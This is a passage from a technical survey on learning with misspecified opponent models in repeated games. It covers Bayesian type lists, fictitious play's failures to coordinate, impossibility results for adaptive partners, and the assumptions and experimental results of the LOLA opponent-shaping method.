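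If the monopolist always charges 2, its best-fitting model is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10. If it always charges 10, every model that fits its sales predicts a revenue above 53 at a price of 2. Neither policy is stable, because each leads the monopolist to expect more revenue from the other price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 with probability 1/36, and its best-fitting model wrongly predicts the same revenue from both prices. More data cannot correct this error, because the true demand curve is not among its models.

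Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into one. They do not show that it must settle. Their players treat the environment as stationary and ignore how their actions affect others' future play, so the theory doesn't cover policies such as tit for tat. The theory also assumes that at least one of a player's models gives positive probability to everything that can happen, which rules out cases like the one in which all three of a learner's weights fell to zero.

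### When wrong types are good enough

A false model does no harm if its errors don't change the player's actions. If the pennies opponent shows heads with probability 0.7, the learner settles on the 0.9 type, shows heads and earns an average of 0.4 points a round, which is the most any player could earn against that opponent. The learner loses points on average only against opponents who show heads with probability between 0.5 and about 0.64, because it settles on the 0.3 type and shows tails when heads would be better.

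Esponda and Pouzo give a similar case from taxation. A worker faces a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate, the tax on the next unit of income, is the same at every income. If the worker fits a straight line with an intercept to past tax bills, and random shocks to income are normally distributed, the line's slope equals the true expected marginal rate at the worker's actual income. The worker then chooses the optimal effort. A worker who instead assumes that tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too hard.

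Albrecht and colleagues ask when HBA can complete a task even though the types in its list are wrong. In their example, the opponent alternates left, right, left, right, and the task is to choose the same side as the opponent once. The list contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each type correctly predicts only about half of the opponent's moves. But both correctly predict that the opponent will go right in the second round, so HBA completes the task by then.

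Now suppose the list holds only a type that alternates right, left, right, left. The learner then chooses the wrong side in every round, always expecting to succeed. Strictly, the posterior is undefined after the first failure, because the only type gave the observed move probability zero. Using a type that predicts the same sequence with 99% confidence avoids this problem, but the learner still chooses the wrong side every time, because the only type on the list keeps all the weight however badly it predicts.

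Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap the learner like this, so that the learner keeps expecting to complete the task, and could complete it, but never does. Their stricter criterion for an optimal list requires the learner to have the same probability of finishing within any given number of rounds as an ideal version that knows the true types. The left-right list meets this criterion only if the prior favours the type that starts with left. Otherwise the learner may miss in the first round, when the ideal version would succeed.

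They check the criterion with probabilistic bisimulation, a method for showing that two processes are equivalent. It sorts the situations that can arise into groups, with finished tasks in a group of their own. If the two versions of the learner always have the same probability of moving from one group to another, the list is optimal, even if it predicts individual moves badly. Efficient software exists for this. However, the check requires the true types, so a designer can use it to test whether a simple list would be adequate against a known opponent, but an agent can't use it against an unknown one. The check also covers only completing a task, not maximising payoffs.

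Some practical evidence suggests that short lists of types can work. At a public science exhibition, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had visitors play against HBA, whose model allowed people to switch between several simple types. HBA won at rock-paper-scissors significantly more often than the visitors or a rival algorithm did.

How much a wrong model hurts play also depends on the planner. Goodman and Lucas (2020) tested two planners in a simple war game in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* They gave each planner 100 versions of an opponent model, with different thresholds for attacking and retreating, and ran 2,000 games with each version. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible game states, generally benefited even from an inaccurate model. An evolutionary planner, which repeatedly mutates a sequence of its own actions and keeps the best, played worse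 with an inaccurate model. It did better with no explicit model when the opponent was unknown and there was little computing time.

### Types that learn during play

One remedy is to put a learning method on the list. In the pennies game, a third type could forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n rounds. After 60 heads in 100 rounds, the observed sequence is about 27 million times as likely under this type as under the 0.3 type. The new type forecasts heads with probability 0.598, and the learner correctly shows heads. Albrecht and colleagues note that if a learning type is guaranteed to learn the opponent's true behaviour, the rest of the list eventually stops being critical.

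That guarantee is itself a realizability assumption. The counting type assumes that the opponent draws every move from one fixed distribution. Against an opponent that alternates left and right, it would keep forecasting a probability of about one half for each move. A type that counts what follows each move would learn the alternation quickly, but would miss a pattern that depends on the last two moves. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) notes that many methods assume the designer knows which parts of the history the opponent reacts to, and that predictions can be very unreliable when this assumption is wrong. An opponent that is learning from the learner's moves is even harder to track.

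The list can be shorter if some numbers in each type are left open. For example, one type could represent all opponents that learn by trial and error, with the learning rate to be estimated. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) keep a separate estimate for each type. They find that updating only one type's estimate after each move can be enough for good performance. A bad early estimate could make the true type assign probability zero to a move that then occurs, which would rule out that type permanently. They avoid this by replacing zeros with very small probabilities. Their method still assumes that the true type is on the list, but each type now covers a range of opponents.

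A third approach changes the update. HBA can add up the probabilities a type gave to the observed moves, instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and colleagues show that this helps when the opponent picks at random each round between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. Multiplication reduces both weights to zero once both moves have appeared, while addition recovers how often the opponent uses each type. But addition is sure to find the right weights only if the types eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as each other. The pennies types do neither, and the long-run payoffs show the cost:

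| Opponent's probability of heads | Payoff per round, multiplying | Payoff per round, adding | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Adding likelihoods instead of multiplying them fixes the missing-type example but makes the learner lose to an opponent that is on the list. Against the opponent that plays heads with probability 0.3, the weights settle at about 0.63 on the correct type and 0.37 on the other, so the averaged forecast for heads is 0.52.

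### Tests that can reject the whole list

The posterior only compares types with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. In the pennies example, a type that showed heads with probability 0.3 would produce 60 or more heads in 100 rounds less than once in a billion times, and the 0.9 type fits even worse. A learner that checked how well each type fit the data could discard both and toss a coin, which would raise its payoff from −0.2 to 0.

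Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, built a general test of a learner's hypothesis about another agent, which runs during play. For each past round, the learner samples a move from the hypothesis, given the same history. It scores how well the real and sampled sequences fit the hypothesis, and records the difference. It then samples more sequences to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and rejects the hypothesis if the recorded difference is too extreme. The hypothesis can be a single type or the whole list, since the weighted average of several types is itself a policy.

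The first experiments used opponents that followed random sequences of probabilities and ignored the other player. Over 10,000 rounds, the test's decisions were often close to 100% correct, whether the opponents had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. The test needed only about 50 extra sampled sequences and a few milliseconds per decision.

The test gave mixed results in 78 different two-action games against opponents that adapted to the other player. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because it uses only the evidence that the learner's own actions generate. If a hypothesis is wrong only about situations that never arise, the test cannot detect the error. The earlier learner that always defected against tit for tat would never fail the test, since all its predictions came true. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the learner act at random to explore more,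 accuracy improved significantly, especially for opponents built as decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low for neural networks, partly because some of them behaved almost identically.

The choice of scores also affects what the test can detect. One of the three scores compares overall frequencies of moves. Used on its own, it performed very poorly on the random opponents, whose move frequencies all even out in the long run. The other two compare the probability of the chosen move with the probabilities of the alternatives. If the hypothesis is a fair coin, these two give every sequence the same score, even one that alternates perfectly.

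A learner can sometimes do best by continuing to act on a type that a test has rejected. Against the opponent that shows heads with probability 0.7, a test would eventually reject the 0.9 type, although that type leads to the best possible play. A learner that then switched to a coin toss would give up 0.4 points a round.

### Nested models

Some agents model the other player as also modelling them. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and a level-k player assumes that its opponent reasons at a lower level. Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes, or interactive POMDPs, are more general. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' types, including what they believe about the environment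 and about the agent itself. These nested beliefs could continue forever, so practical solvers stop at a finite level. Even so, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy judged the solution methods infeasible for most problems when they proposed HBA.

Stopping at a finite level makes the calculation possible, but it leaves opponents at the player's own level off the list. A level-2 player's list contains only levels 0 and 1, so when two level-2 players meet, neither has the other's policy on its list. Raising both players to level 3 does not solve the problem. Higher-order versions of LOLA nest their assumptions about learning in much the same way.

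Suppose, for example, that in rock-paper-scissors level 0 plays rock, so level 1 plays paper and level 2, expecting paper, plays scissors. To avoid zero probabilities, the level-2 player assumes that levels 0 and 1 each make either of their other two moves 5% of the time. When two level-2 players meet, both play scissors. Scissors has the same 5% probability under levels 0 and 1, so seeing it never changes the weight either player puts on each level. Both players keep expecting paper, and every round is a tie.

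This outcome doesn't depend on a particular prior. A player who considers these two opponent types plays scissors only if level 1 has more than two thirds of the weight, and otherwise plays paper. But if both players start with paper, each takes the other's move as strong evidence that the other is level 1, and both soon switch to scissors.

A test would soon reject both types, since repeated scissors is very unlikely under either. The players could then add a type that plays scissors and respond with rock. If both do this at the same time, each expects scissors from an opponent that has just switched to rock, so both lists are wrong again.

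## Opponents that adapt to the learner

A learning rule is itself a policy, so a hypothesis class can contain an opponent that keeps changing. Such change (non-stationarity) therefore doesn't by itself explain failures like the one in rock-paper-scissors, although people often blame it.

Fictitious play is one of the oldest such rules. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed it in 1949 as an algorithm for computing equilibria. Each player starts with a weight for each of the other player's actions and adds 1 to an action's weight whenever the other player uses it. The player then treats each action's share of the total weight as its probability and plays a best response to those probabilities.

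Suppose the player who wants the faces to differ in matching pennies uses fictitious play, with starting weights of 1 on heads and √2 on tails. Because √2 is irrational, the two weights are never equal and the rule never has to break a tie. The player first expects tails, so it shows heads. If the matcher also shows heads, the weights become 2 and √2, and the player shows tails next. A matcher that knows the rule can calculate each move in advance and win every round, even though its opponent changes its move each time. If the matcher instead believes the opponent's probabilities are fixed, and therefore uses fictitious play itself, it wins only half the rounds in the long run.

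The opponent is equally changeable in both cases, and only the matcher's class differs. Realizability fails if the class contains only stationary policies. It can also fail with a richer class if the opponent's rule depends on the learner's, because enlarging the class can change the learner's rule and therefore the opponent's.

### Two players who never coordinate

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, explain that fictitious play is Bayesian updating on the belief that the opponent draws every move from one fixed but unknown distribution. The starting weights define a Dirichlet prior over that distribution. The earlier counting type, which forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), is the case where both weights are 1. A player with this belief expects their own moves to have no effect on the opponent's later ones, so it makes sense to maximise only the current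 round's payoff.

Suppose two players using fictitious play choose between A and B. Each earns 1 point if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both start with a weight of 1 on A and √2 on B.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Each expects the other to choose | Both choose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | B (59%) | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | A (59%) | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.41 | B (55%) | A | 0 |
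| 4 | 3 | 2.41 | A (55%) | B | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.41 | B (53%) | A | 0 |

The pattern continues forever. Each player expects slightly more than half a point from every round but always gets nothing. The observed frequencies approach one half each, the probabilities in the game's mixed equilibrium, where the players would average half a point a round. Someone who looked only at the players' beliefs would conclude that they had learned the equilibrium.

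Their forecasts never improve on a coin toss, even though the sequence A, B, A, B is regular. They give each move that occurs a probability just under one half, so their log loss stays just above 0.69 nats a round. A Dirichlet prior over fixed distributions assigns probability zero to endless alternation, so absolute continuity fails and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply. In Fudenberg and Kreps's own example, a version of the battle of the sexes, the frequencies approach 2/3 and 1/3 while both players earn zero in every round. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern.

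Suppose one player does notice, and assigns a prior probability of 1% to the hypothesis that the other is using fictitious play with these starting weights. It keeps 99% on its old belief and still maximises its payoff one round at a time. The new hypothesis predicts every move correctly, while the old belief gives each of those moves a probability below 50%. By round 4 the player thinks the other is 51% likely to choose B, so it chooses A. The other player does choose B, and both earn 1 point in that round and every later one.

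If both players add the hypothesis, both choose A in round 4 and earn nothing. Neither is following fictitious play any longer, so the hypothesis is false, and round 4 refutes it. Both players go back to their counts and make matching choices in every later round as well. Each player's enlarged class would have contained the opponent's rule if the opponent had not added the hypothesis too. The learner that added *probe* to its class had the same problem.

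### How fragile the pattern is

In games with two actions each, this failure depends on special payoffs. If one player earned 1.1 points instead of 1 for choosing A against B, the two players would choose different actions from round 12 onward. Fudenberg and Kreps note that for generic payoffs in such games, the players' actions become uncorrelated in the long run.

The example also depends on the starting weight of √2, which prevents exact ties. With equal starting weights, the players would face a tie every second round, and tossing coins to break the ties would soon lead them to choose different actions. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that in two-action coordination games, random tie-breaking almost surely prevents a player's average payoff from falling below its minmax payoff.

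Fictitious play can fail to converge in larger games for other reasons. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, imagine two groups of academics who want to agree on a doctrine. There are three doctrines, each with two versions, and two further actions that only start the process. The groups keep choosing different versions of the same doctrine. Their disagreements last 2, 14 and then 74 rounds, and each later one lasts about five times as long as the one before. A single deviation could end this cycle, so Foster and Young also give a more robust example, in which two riders choosing horses on a merry-go-round chase each other around it forever.

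One remedy changes the players' behaviour to fit their beliefs. In *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015), players gradually switch from best responses to moves drawn at random according to how often they have played each one. The assumption that the opponent draws from a fixed distribution then becomes approximately true. In the A-B game, the players would average about half a point a round instead of zero.

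### Zero-sum games and Shapley's cycle

The stationary belief is just as false in zero-sum games, but it does much less damage there. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players use fictitious play in a two-player zero-sum game, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game, which is what each can guarantee by playing optimally. This is partly because one player's loss is the other's gain, so their mistakes cannot make both of them lose, whereas in the A-B game they do.

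The moves usually keep cycling, in longer and longer runs, and even their frequencies need not settle. In some zero-sum games, one player has a region of equilibrium strategies. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that if each of these strategies uses all of the player's actions, and neither player has a strictly dominated action, then fictitious play cannot converge to a single point. Robinson's theorem also doesn't cover other kinds of opponent, such as a matcher that knows the rule, which beats a fictitious player in every round.

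Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may never approach equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley found an example in 1964, a variation on rock-paper-scissors played by fictitious play. Because the rule counts all past rounds equally, a player needs more and more new evidence to switch actions as the game goes on, and in Shapley's game the runs of the same action grow exponentially. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reports an example in which the first player had used its three actions 31%, 60% and 9% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 39%, 6% and 55% of the time after a million. The paper's solution is to choose the starting point at random.

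### Influence that a stationary model cannot represent

A learner with only stationary hypotheses also misses chances to influence its opponent. Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate this with the game below, in which the opponent uses fictitious play. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays top | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Learner plays bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

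Bottom gives the learner 1 point more than top whichever column the opponent chooses, so a learner that treats the opponent as stationary always plays bottom. The opponent responds with left, and the learner earns 2 points a round. If the learner always played top, the opponent would switch to right, and the learner would earn 3.

The learner can do better still by using the opponent's exact rule. The opponent prefers right whenever it thinks the probability of top is more than one third. A learner that plays top slightly more than a third of the time, and bottom otherwise, can therefore average almost 3.67 points. After 100 rounds of bottom, the learner would first have to play top about 50 times, earning 1 point each time. In a stationary model these rounds look like pure loss, because the learner's moves don't affect the opponent's next move. Opponent-shaping methods are designed to achieve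 the same kind of gain against opponents that learn by following gradients.

### Experiments that change the partner

Against a stationary opponent in a simultaneous game, the learner does not need to experiment, because it sees the opponent's move whatever it plays and can work out what every other action would have earned. When the opponent reacts to the learner, experiments become useful but also risky.

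Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, describe a case where experimenting could only help the learner. A central bank values low unemployment at 2 points and low inflation at 1. It wrongly believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, so it chooses high inflation and earns 2. Like the earlier learner that always defected against tit for tat, it never sees evidence against its belief. In this model the public always chooses low unemployment, so if the bank tried low inflation once, it would earn 3 and correct its belief.

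*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a case where testing a partner can permanently remove the chance of a higher payoff. The learner has two actions, and its partner is one of two grim-trigger players. One partner rewards the first action with 2 points a round, but after a single use of the second action it switches permanently to a safe move that pays 1. The other partner does the reverse. The learner's first move reveals which partner it has, but if that move is wrong, the learner can then get only 1 point a round. It can guarantee an average of at most 1.5, by choosing its first action with a coin toss. Loftin and Oliehoek think a milder version is realistic, since a partner might well fall back on a safe strategy when the learner does not behave as expected.

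A longer opening makes the learner much less likely to succeed. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma has a secret sequence of ten cooperations and defections. It defects for the first ten rounds. If the learner's moves in those rounds match the sequence, the partner then plays tit for tat, and otherwise it defects forever. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and the learner gets one attempt, which rules out only the sequence it tried if it fails. Any algorithm's chances of opening with each sequence add up to 1, so its chance of success is at most 1/1,024 against at least one of these partners.

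A Bayesian learner that gives each of the 1,024 partners equal weight has a grain of truth in its prior and could predict its partner's moves almost perfectly. But it would still nearly always end up with 1 point a round, when the right opening would have led to 3.

The problem is easier if the partner accepts the sequence at any time. A string of 1,033 moves can contain every ten-move sequence, so the learner is sure to find the right one, and losses during the search don't affect its long-run average. But with a secret sequence of 100 moves, the search could take more than 10^30 rounds.

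### No algorithm works with every forgiving partner

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that forgiveness is not enough even when the learner has unlimited time. In their setting, the learner knows its own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and plays an infinitely repeated game. They measure adaptive regret, a long-run version of policy regret. It is the gap between the learner's average payoff and the average it would have earned by playing the best of a finite set of fixed strategies from the start.

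A partner is open-ended if the long-run average payoff from following any one of the fixed strategies from now on does not depend on what has happened so far. A partner that uses fictitious play is open-ended towards fixed actions in every fully cooperative game. By the theorem, there are games in which, for any learning algorithm, some open-ended partner causes it to have positive adaptive regret.

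The proof uses a coordination game with N actions and a reward of 1 for matching, 0 otherwise. Each fixed strategy repeats one action. Loftin and Oliehoek build a different partner depending on whether the learner ever stops switching.

If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has very probably settled. After that, the partner plays a particular action e whenever the learner's last move was e, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Repeating e would earn 1 point a round in the long run, and repeating any other action would earn 1/N. Nothing distinguishes e during the random phase, so e can be whichever action the learner is least likely to settle on. With ten actions, the learner averages at most about 0.2 points a round, when it could have earned 1 by repeating e.

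If the learner never stops switching, the partner matches any action, but only after the learner has repeated it long enough. The partner knows the learner's algorithm, so it can calculate how long the learner is likely to persist and wait longer than that. It makes each successive wait more certain to outlast the learner, which keeps small the chance that the learner ever outlasts one. The learner almost always gives up too soon and averages about 1/N, although repeating any action forever would have earned an average of 1.

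Some algorithms settle with a certain probability and otherwise keep switching. Combining the two constructions covers these as well, and gives a general lower bound on regret:

regret ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − ε]²

Here ε can be arbitrarily small. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof fixes the algorithm first and then constructs a partner to defeat it, so a different algorithm might do well with the same partner. The theorem rules out a universal method, but it doesn't show that adaptive partners are hard to work with in general. For instance, if the partner in this coordination game uses fictitious play, the learner can repeat one action until the partner follows.

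When an algorithm decides at random whether it will ever settle, the partner that defeats it may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could avoid adaptive regret against every computable open-ended partner.

### Restrictions that restore learning

The known guarantees assume a limit on how long the learner must wait to evaluate a strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if, after any history, the average payoff from following a fixed strategy for s rounds is expected to be within c·s^(−r) of its long-run value, where c is a constant and r is greater than 1/4. A test of a given length is then equally informative at every stage of the game. The existing strategic experts algorithm guarantees no adaptive regret against flexible partners. The earlier guarantee for opponents with bounded memory is of the same kind.

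Fictitious play is forgiving but not flexible. In the game with the two grim triggers, suppose the partner instead uses fictitious play and the learner has chosen its first action 1,000 times. If the learner then tests its second action for 500 rounds, it earns 0 in each, even though that action would eventually earn 2 a round. The test must last more than 1,000 rounds, and the required length grows in proportion to the history. One algorithm can handle growth in this length only if it is slower than the fourth root of the number of rounds played.

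Limiting the partner's memory solves this problem. A fictitious player that counts only the last 100 rounds forgets everything else after at most 100 repetitions of an action. Forgetting can also break the cycles in coordination games. Foster and Young report that players coordinate in the long run with probability one if they eventually forget old moves and sometimes deviate at random.

Changing the measure of success is less effective. One could compare the learner's payoff only with what a fixed strategy could still earn after the worst possible history, which would excuse early mistakes such as setting off a grim trigger. The lower bound on regret stays the same, however, because the partners in the impossibility proof never punish anyone permanently.

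Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts rationally. One version requires the partner to use the simplest program among the best responses to its beliefs about the learner. A partner that is certain the learner will always choose the first action would have no reason to prepare a grim trigger, because always playing the matching move earns as much with a simpler program. A partner that is unsure which action the learner will choose may still adapt. The other version places partners in a hierarchy like the level-k one, with stationary strategies at level 0, and caps the partner's level. Either condition might exclude partners that delay cooperation only to outlast the learner, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove no guarantee for either.

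Even when the partner adapts rationally, coordination can fail if the learner is unsuitable. In the A-B game, both players respond optimally to their beliefs and still earn nothing. Fictitious play fits at level 1 of the hierarchy because it assumes its opponent is stationary. A level-2 learner could predict a fictitious player and coordinate with it, but if two level-2 learners played each other, each would again be outside the other's model class.

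## What LOLA assumes about how its opponent learns

The naive learner is the machine-learning counterpart of a fictitious player. It treats the other players as fixed and follows the gradient of its own payoff, changing its policy's parameters slightly at each update in the direction that raises that payoff fastest. An agent that knew this rule could predict the next update and choose its own behaviour to influence it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced such an agent, LOLA, and much of the later work on opponent shaping modifies or replaces it. LOLA's hypothesis class contains only one learning rule, so realizability requires the opponent to follow exactly that rule.

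### The imagined step

Write θ1 and θ2 for the parameters of the agent and its opponent, and V1 and V2 for their expected discounted payoffs, which depend on both sets of parameters. If the agent were a naive learner with learning rate α, it would update by

θ1 ← θ1 + α ∇1V1,

where ∇1 is the gradient with respect to θ1. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take a step of this kind on its own payoff:

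Δθ2 = η ∇2V2

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that the agent attributes to its opponent. The agent then tries to maximise its payoff as it will be after that step, V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2). For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · ∇2V1.

The added term multiplies the opponent's movement by what the agent gains from it. The opponent's gradient depends on how the agent plays, so Δθ2 is a function of θ1, and the agent can differentiate through it. This produces the LOLA update:

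θ1 ← θ1 + α [∇1V1 + η (∇1∇2V2) ∇2V1]

The first term in the brackets is the naive gradient. In the second, ∇2V1 is the direction of change in the opponent's parameters that would raise V1 fastest, and the matrix ∇1∇2V2 describes how a change in the agent's parameters would alter the opponent's next step. Their product favours changes in the agent's parameters that increase what the opponent gains by moving in that direction.

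The full derivative has one more term, which adjusts the agent's policy to the step the opponent will take anyway. Foerster and colleagues leave it out. An earlier method, look-ahead, makes only that adjustment and is not designed to influence the step.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma with one parameter per player shows how the terms compete. The opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent copies the opponent's last move with probability r and otherwise defects, so r measures how far it reciprocates. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are

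V1 = 1 + 4y − ry − ry²

V2 = 1 − y + 4ry − ry².

Suppose r and y are both 1/2. The agent's naive gradient is −0.75 because the agent loses points by returning cooperation, so a naive learner reciprocates less and less. But V1 rises at a rate of 3 as y increases, and the opponent's gradient rises at a rate of 3 as r increases. LOLA's gradient is therefore −0.75 + 9η, and the agent reciprocates more if η is above 1/12, or about 0.083. Look-ahead gives −0.75 − η, which makes the agent reciprocate even less than a naive learner would.

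### What the derivation presumes

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner that takes one gradient step for each of the agent's updates. If the opponent has instead stopped learning and stays at y = 1/2, a LOLA agent with η = 0.1 settles at r = 0.75 and earns 2.44 points a round, whereas always defecting would earn 3. The agent earns less because it still tries to influence an opponent that no longer responds. Even when the opponent does learn, LOLA looks only one step ahead, a limitation that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists alongside the need to know the opponent's learning rule.

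The agent must also choose a look-ahead rate. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) points out that this rate need not equal the opponent's real learning rate. In the example, an agent that assumes a rate of 0.1 reciprocates more than one that assumes 0.05, however fast the opponent actually learns.

The update also contains V2, so the agent has to know the opponent's payoffs. If the opponent in the example cared equally about both players' points, it would move towards cooperation even at r = 0, and the agent would not need to reciprocate. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticise shaping methods for treating opponents' preferences as fixed. In their alternative, each player gives the other's payoff an adjustable weight. The agent assumes that, apart from noise, the opponent changes its weight in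 proportion to the agent's own changes, and it estimates that proportion. This method still assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, payoffs and gradients.

### Estimating the opponent's parameters

LOLA's formula also requires the opponent's parameters, θ2, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore built a version with opponent modelling, in which the agent estimates θ2 by looking for the parameters that make the opponent's observed moves most probable. Because the opponent keeps changing, the agent keeps refitting to the most recent moves.

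This adds a second realizability assumption, which is that the class of policies the agent fits contains the opponent's current policy. Suppose the class contains only policies that depend on the last round, while the opponent defects only after the agent defects twice in a row. If the agent has been alternating between cooperation and defection, it has seen the opponent cooperate every time, and a policy in the class fits the data perfectly. The fitted policy implies that constant defection would earn the agent 5 points a round, but the opponent would start defecting after two rounds, and the agent would then earn 1 point a round.

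*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that LOLA's update depends on how the parameters encode the policy, so even a perfect estimate of the opponent's policy may not be enough to compute it. In the example, suppose the opponent's program stores a number u and cooperates with probability y = 2u. A gradient step on u then changes y four times as much as a step on y itself. With a look-ahead rate of 0.03, LOLA's gradient is −0.48 if the parameter is y and +0.33 if it is u. The opponent's policy is the same in both cases, so observing its moves cannot reveal which parameter it uses.

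Foerster and colleagues measured the effect of estimating the opponent's parameters in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever collects it, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Over ten training runs, pairs of naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and bias from the fitted parameters.

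### The original experiments

In the main experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The prisoner's dilemma used a discount factor of 0.96. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player −3. The table gives results from 50 training runs, with both players using the same method. "Exact" means the players computed the gradients from the payoff formulas, and "sampled" means they estimated them from simulated play.

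| Both players | Prisoner's dilemma: plays tit for tat | Prisoner's dilemma: average payoff | Matching pennies: plays the equilibrium | Matching pennies: standard deviation of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The naive learners almost always ended in mutual defection, while the LOLA agents mostly cooperated. In matching pennies, the naive learners adopted nearly deterministic policies that an opponent could exploit, whereas the LOLA agents learned to choose heads and tails about equally often. LOLA achieved these results even though its central assumption was false. Each LOLA agent assumed that its opponent was a naive learner, but the opponent was another LOLA agent.

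The round-robin tournament tested other violations by including four rivals that don't take the gradient steps LOLA assumes. Two were Q-learners, which estimate the value of actions from experience. The third gradually shifted probability towards the action with the highest estimated value, and the fourth, called "win or learn fast", changed its learning rate depending on whether it was winning. Each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA still had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but it finished near the middle in matching pennies.

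Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. These are its average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, alongside those of the other two learners:

| Learner's payoff against | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

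Against a LOLA agent, the second-order agent earned less than an ordinary LOLA agent did, even though only the second-order agent had the right kind of opponent model. Foerster and colleagues took this as early evidence that LOLA would not lead to an arms race of ever higher-order agents. But they tested only gradient-based rivals, and thought that an adversary using a broader search might still exploit LOLA.

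### LOLA against later methods

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, closely reproduced LOLA's original payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They then entered the version with opponent modelling in a tournament against newer methods, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and most methods updated their policies between matches. LOLA's look-ahead rate equaled the naive learner's real learning rate. When they met, LOLA averaged 2.90 points a round and the naive learner 2.60, both close to the 3 points each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

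The other opponents did not learn in the way LOLA assumes. M-FOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG and DUOS had learned in earlier training how to influence other learners, while Reciprocator gives itself extra reward for responding in kind to its opponent's influence. The table compares LOLA with a naive learner facing the same opponents.

| Opponent | LOLA's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 1.53 | 1.08 |
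| M-FOS, seeing only past play | 1.31 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| COALA-PG | 1.37 | 1.93 |
| POLA | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| Reciprocator | 2.72 | 1.93 |
| DUOS | 2.76 | 0.90 |

LOLA averaged 1.83 points against these seven opponents, while the naive learner averaged 1.50. LOLA ranked second of nine overall. In matching pennies, however, it lost on average to all six opponents and ranked sixth of seven, ahead of only the naive learner.

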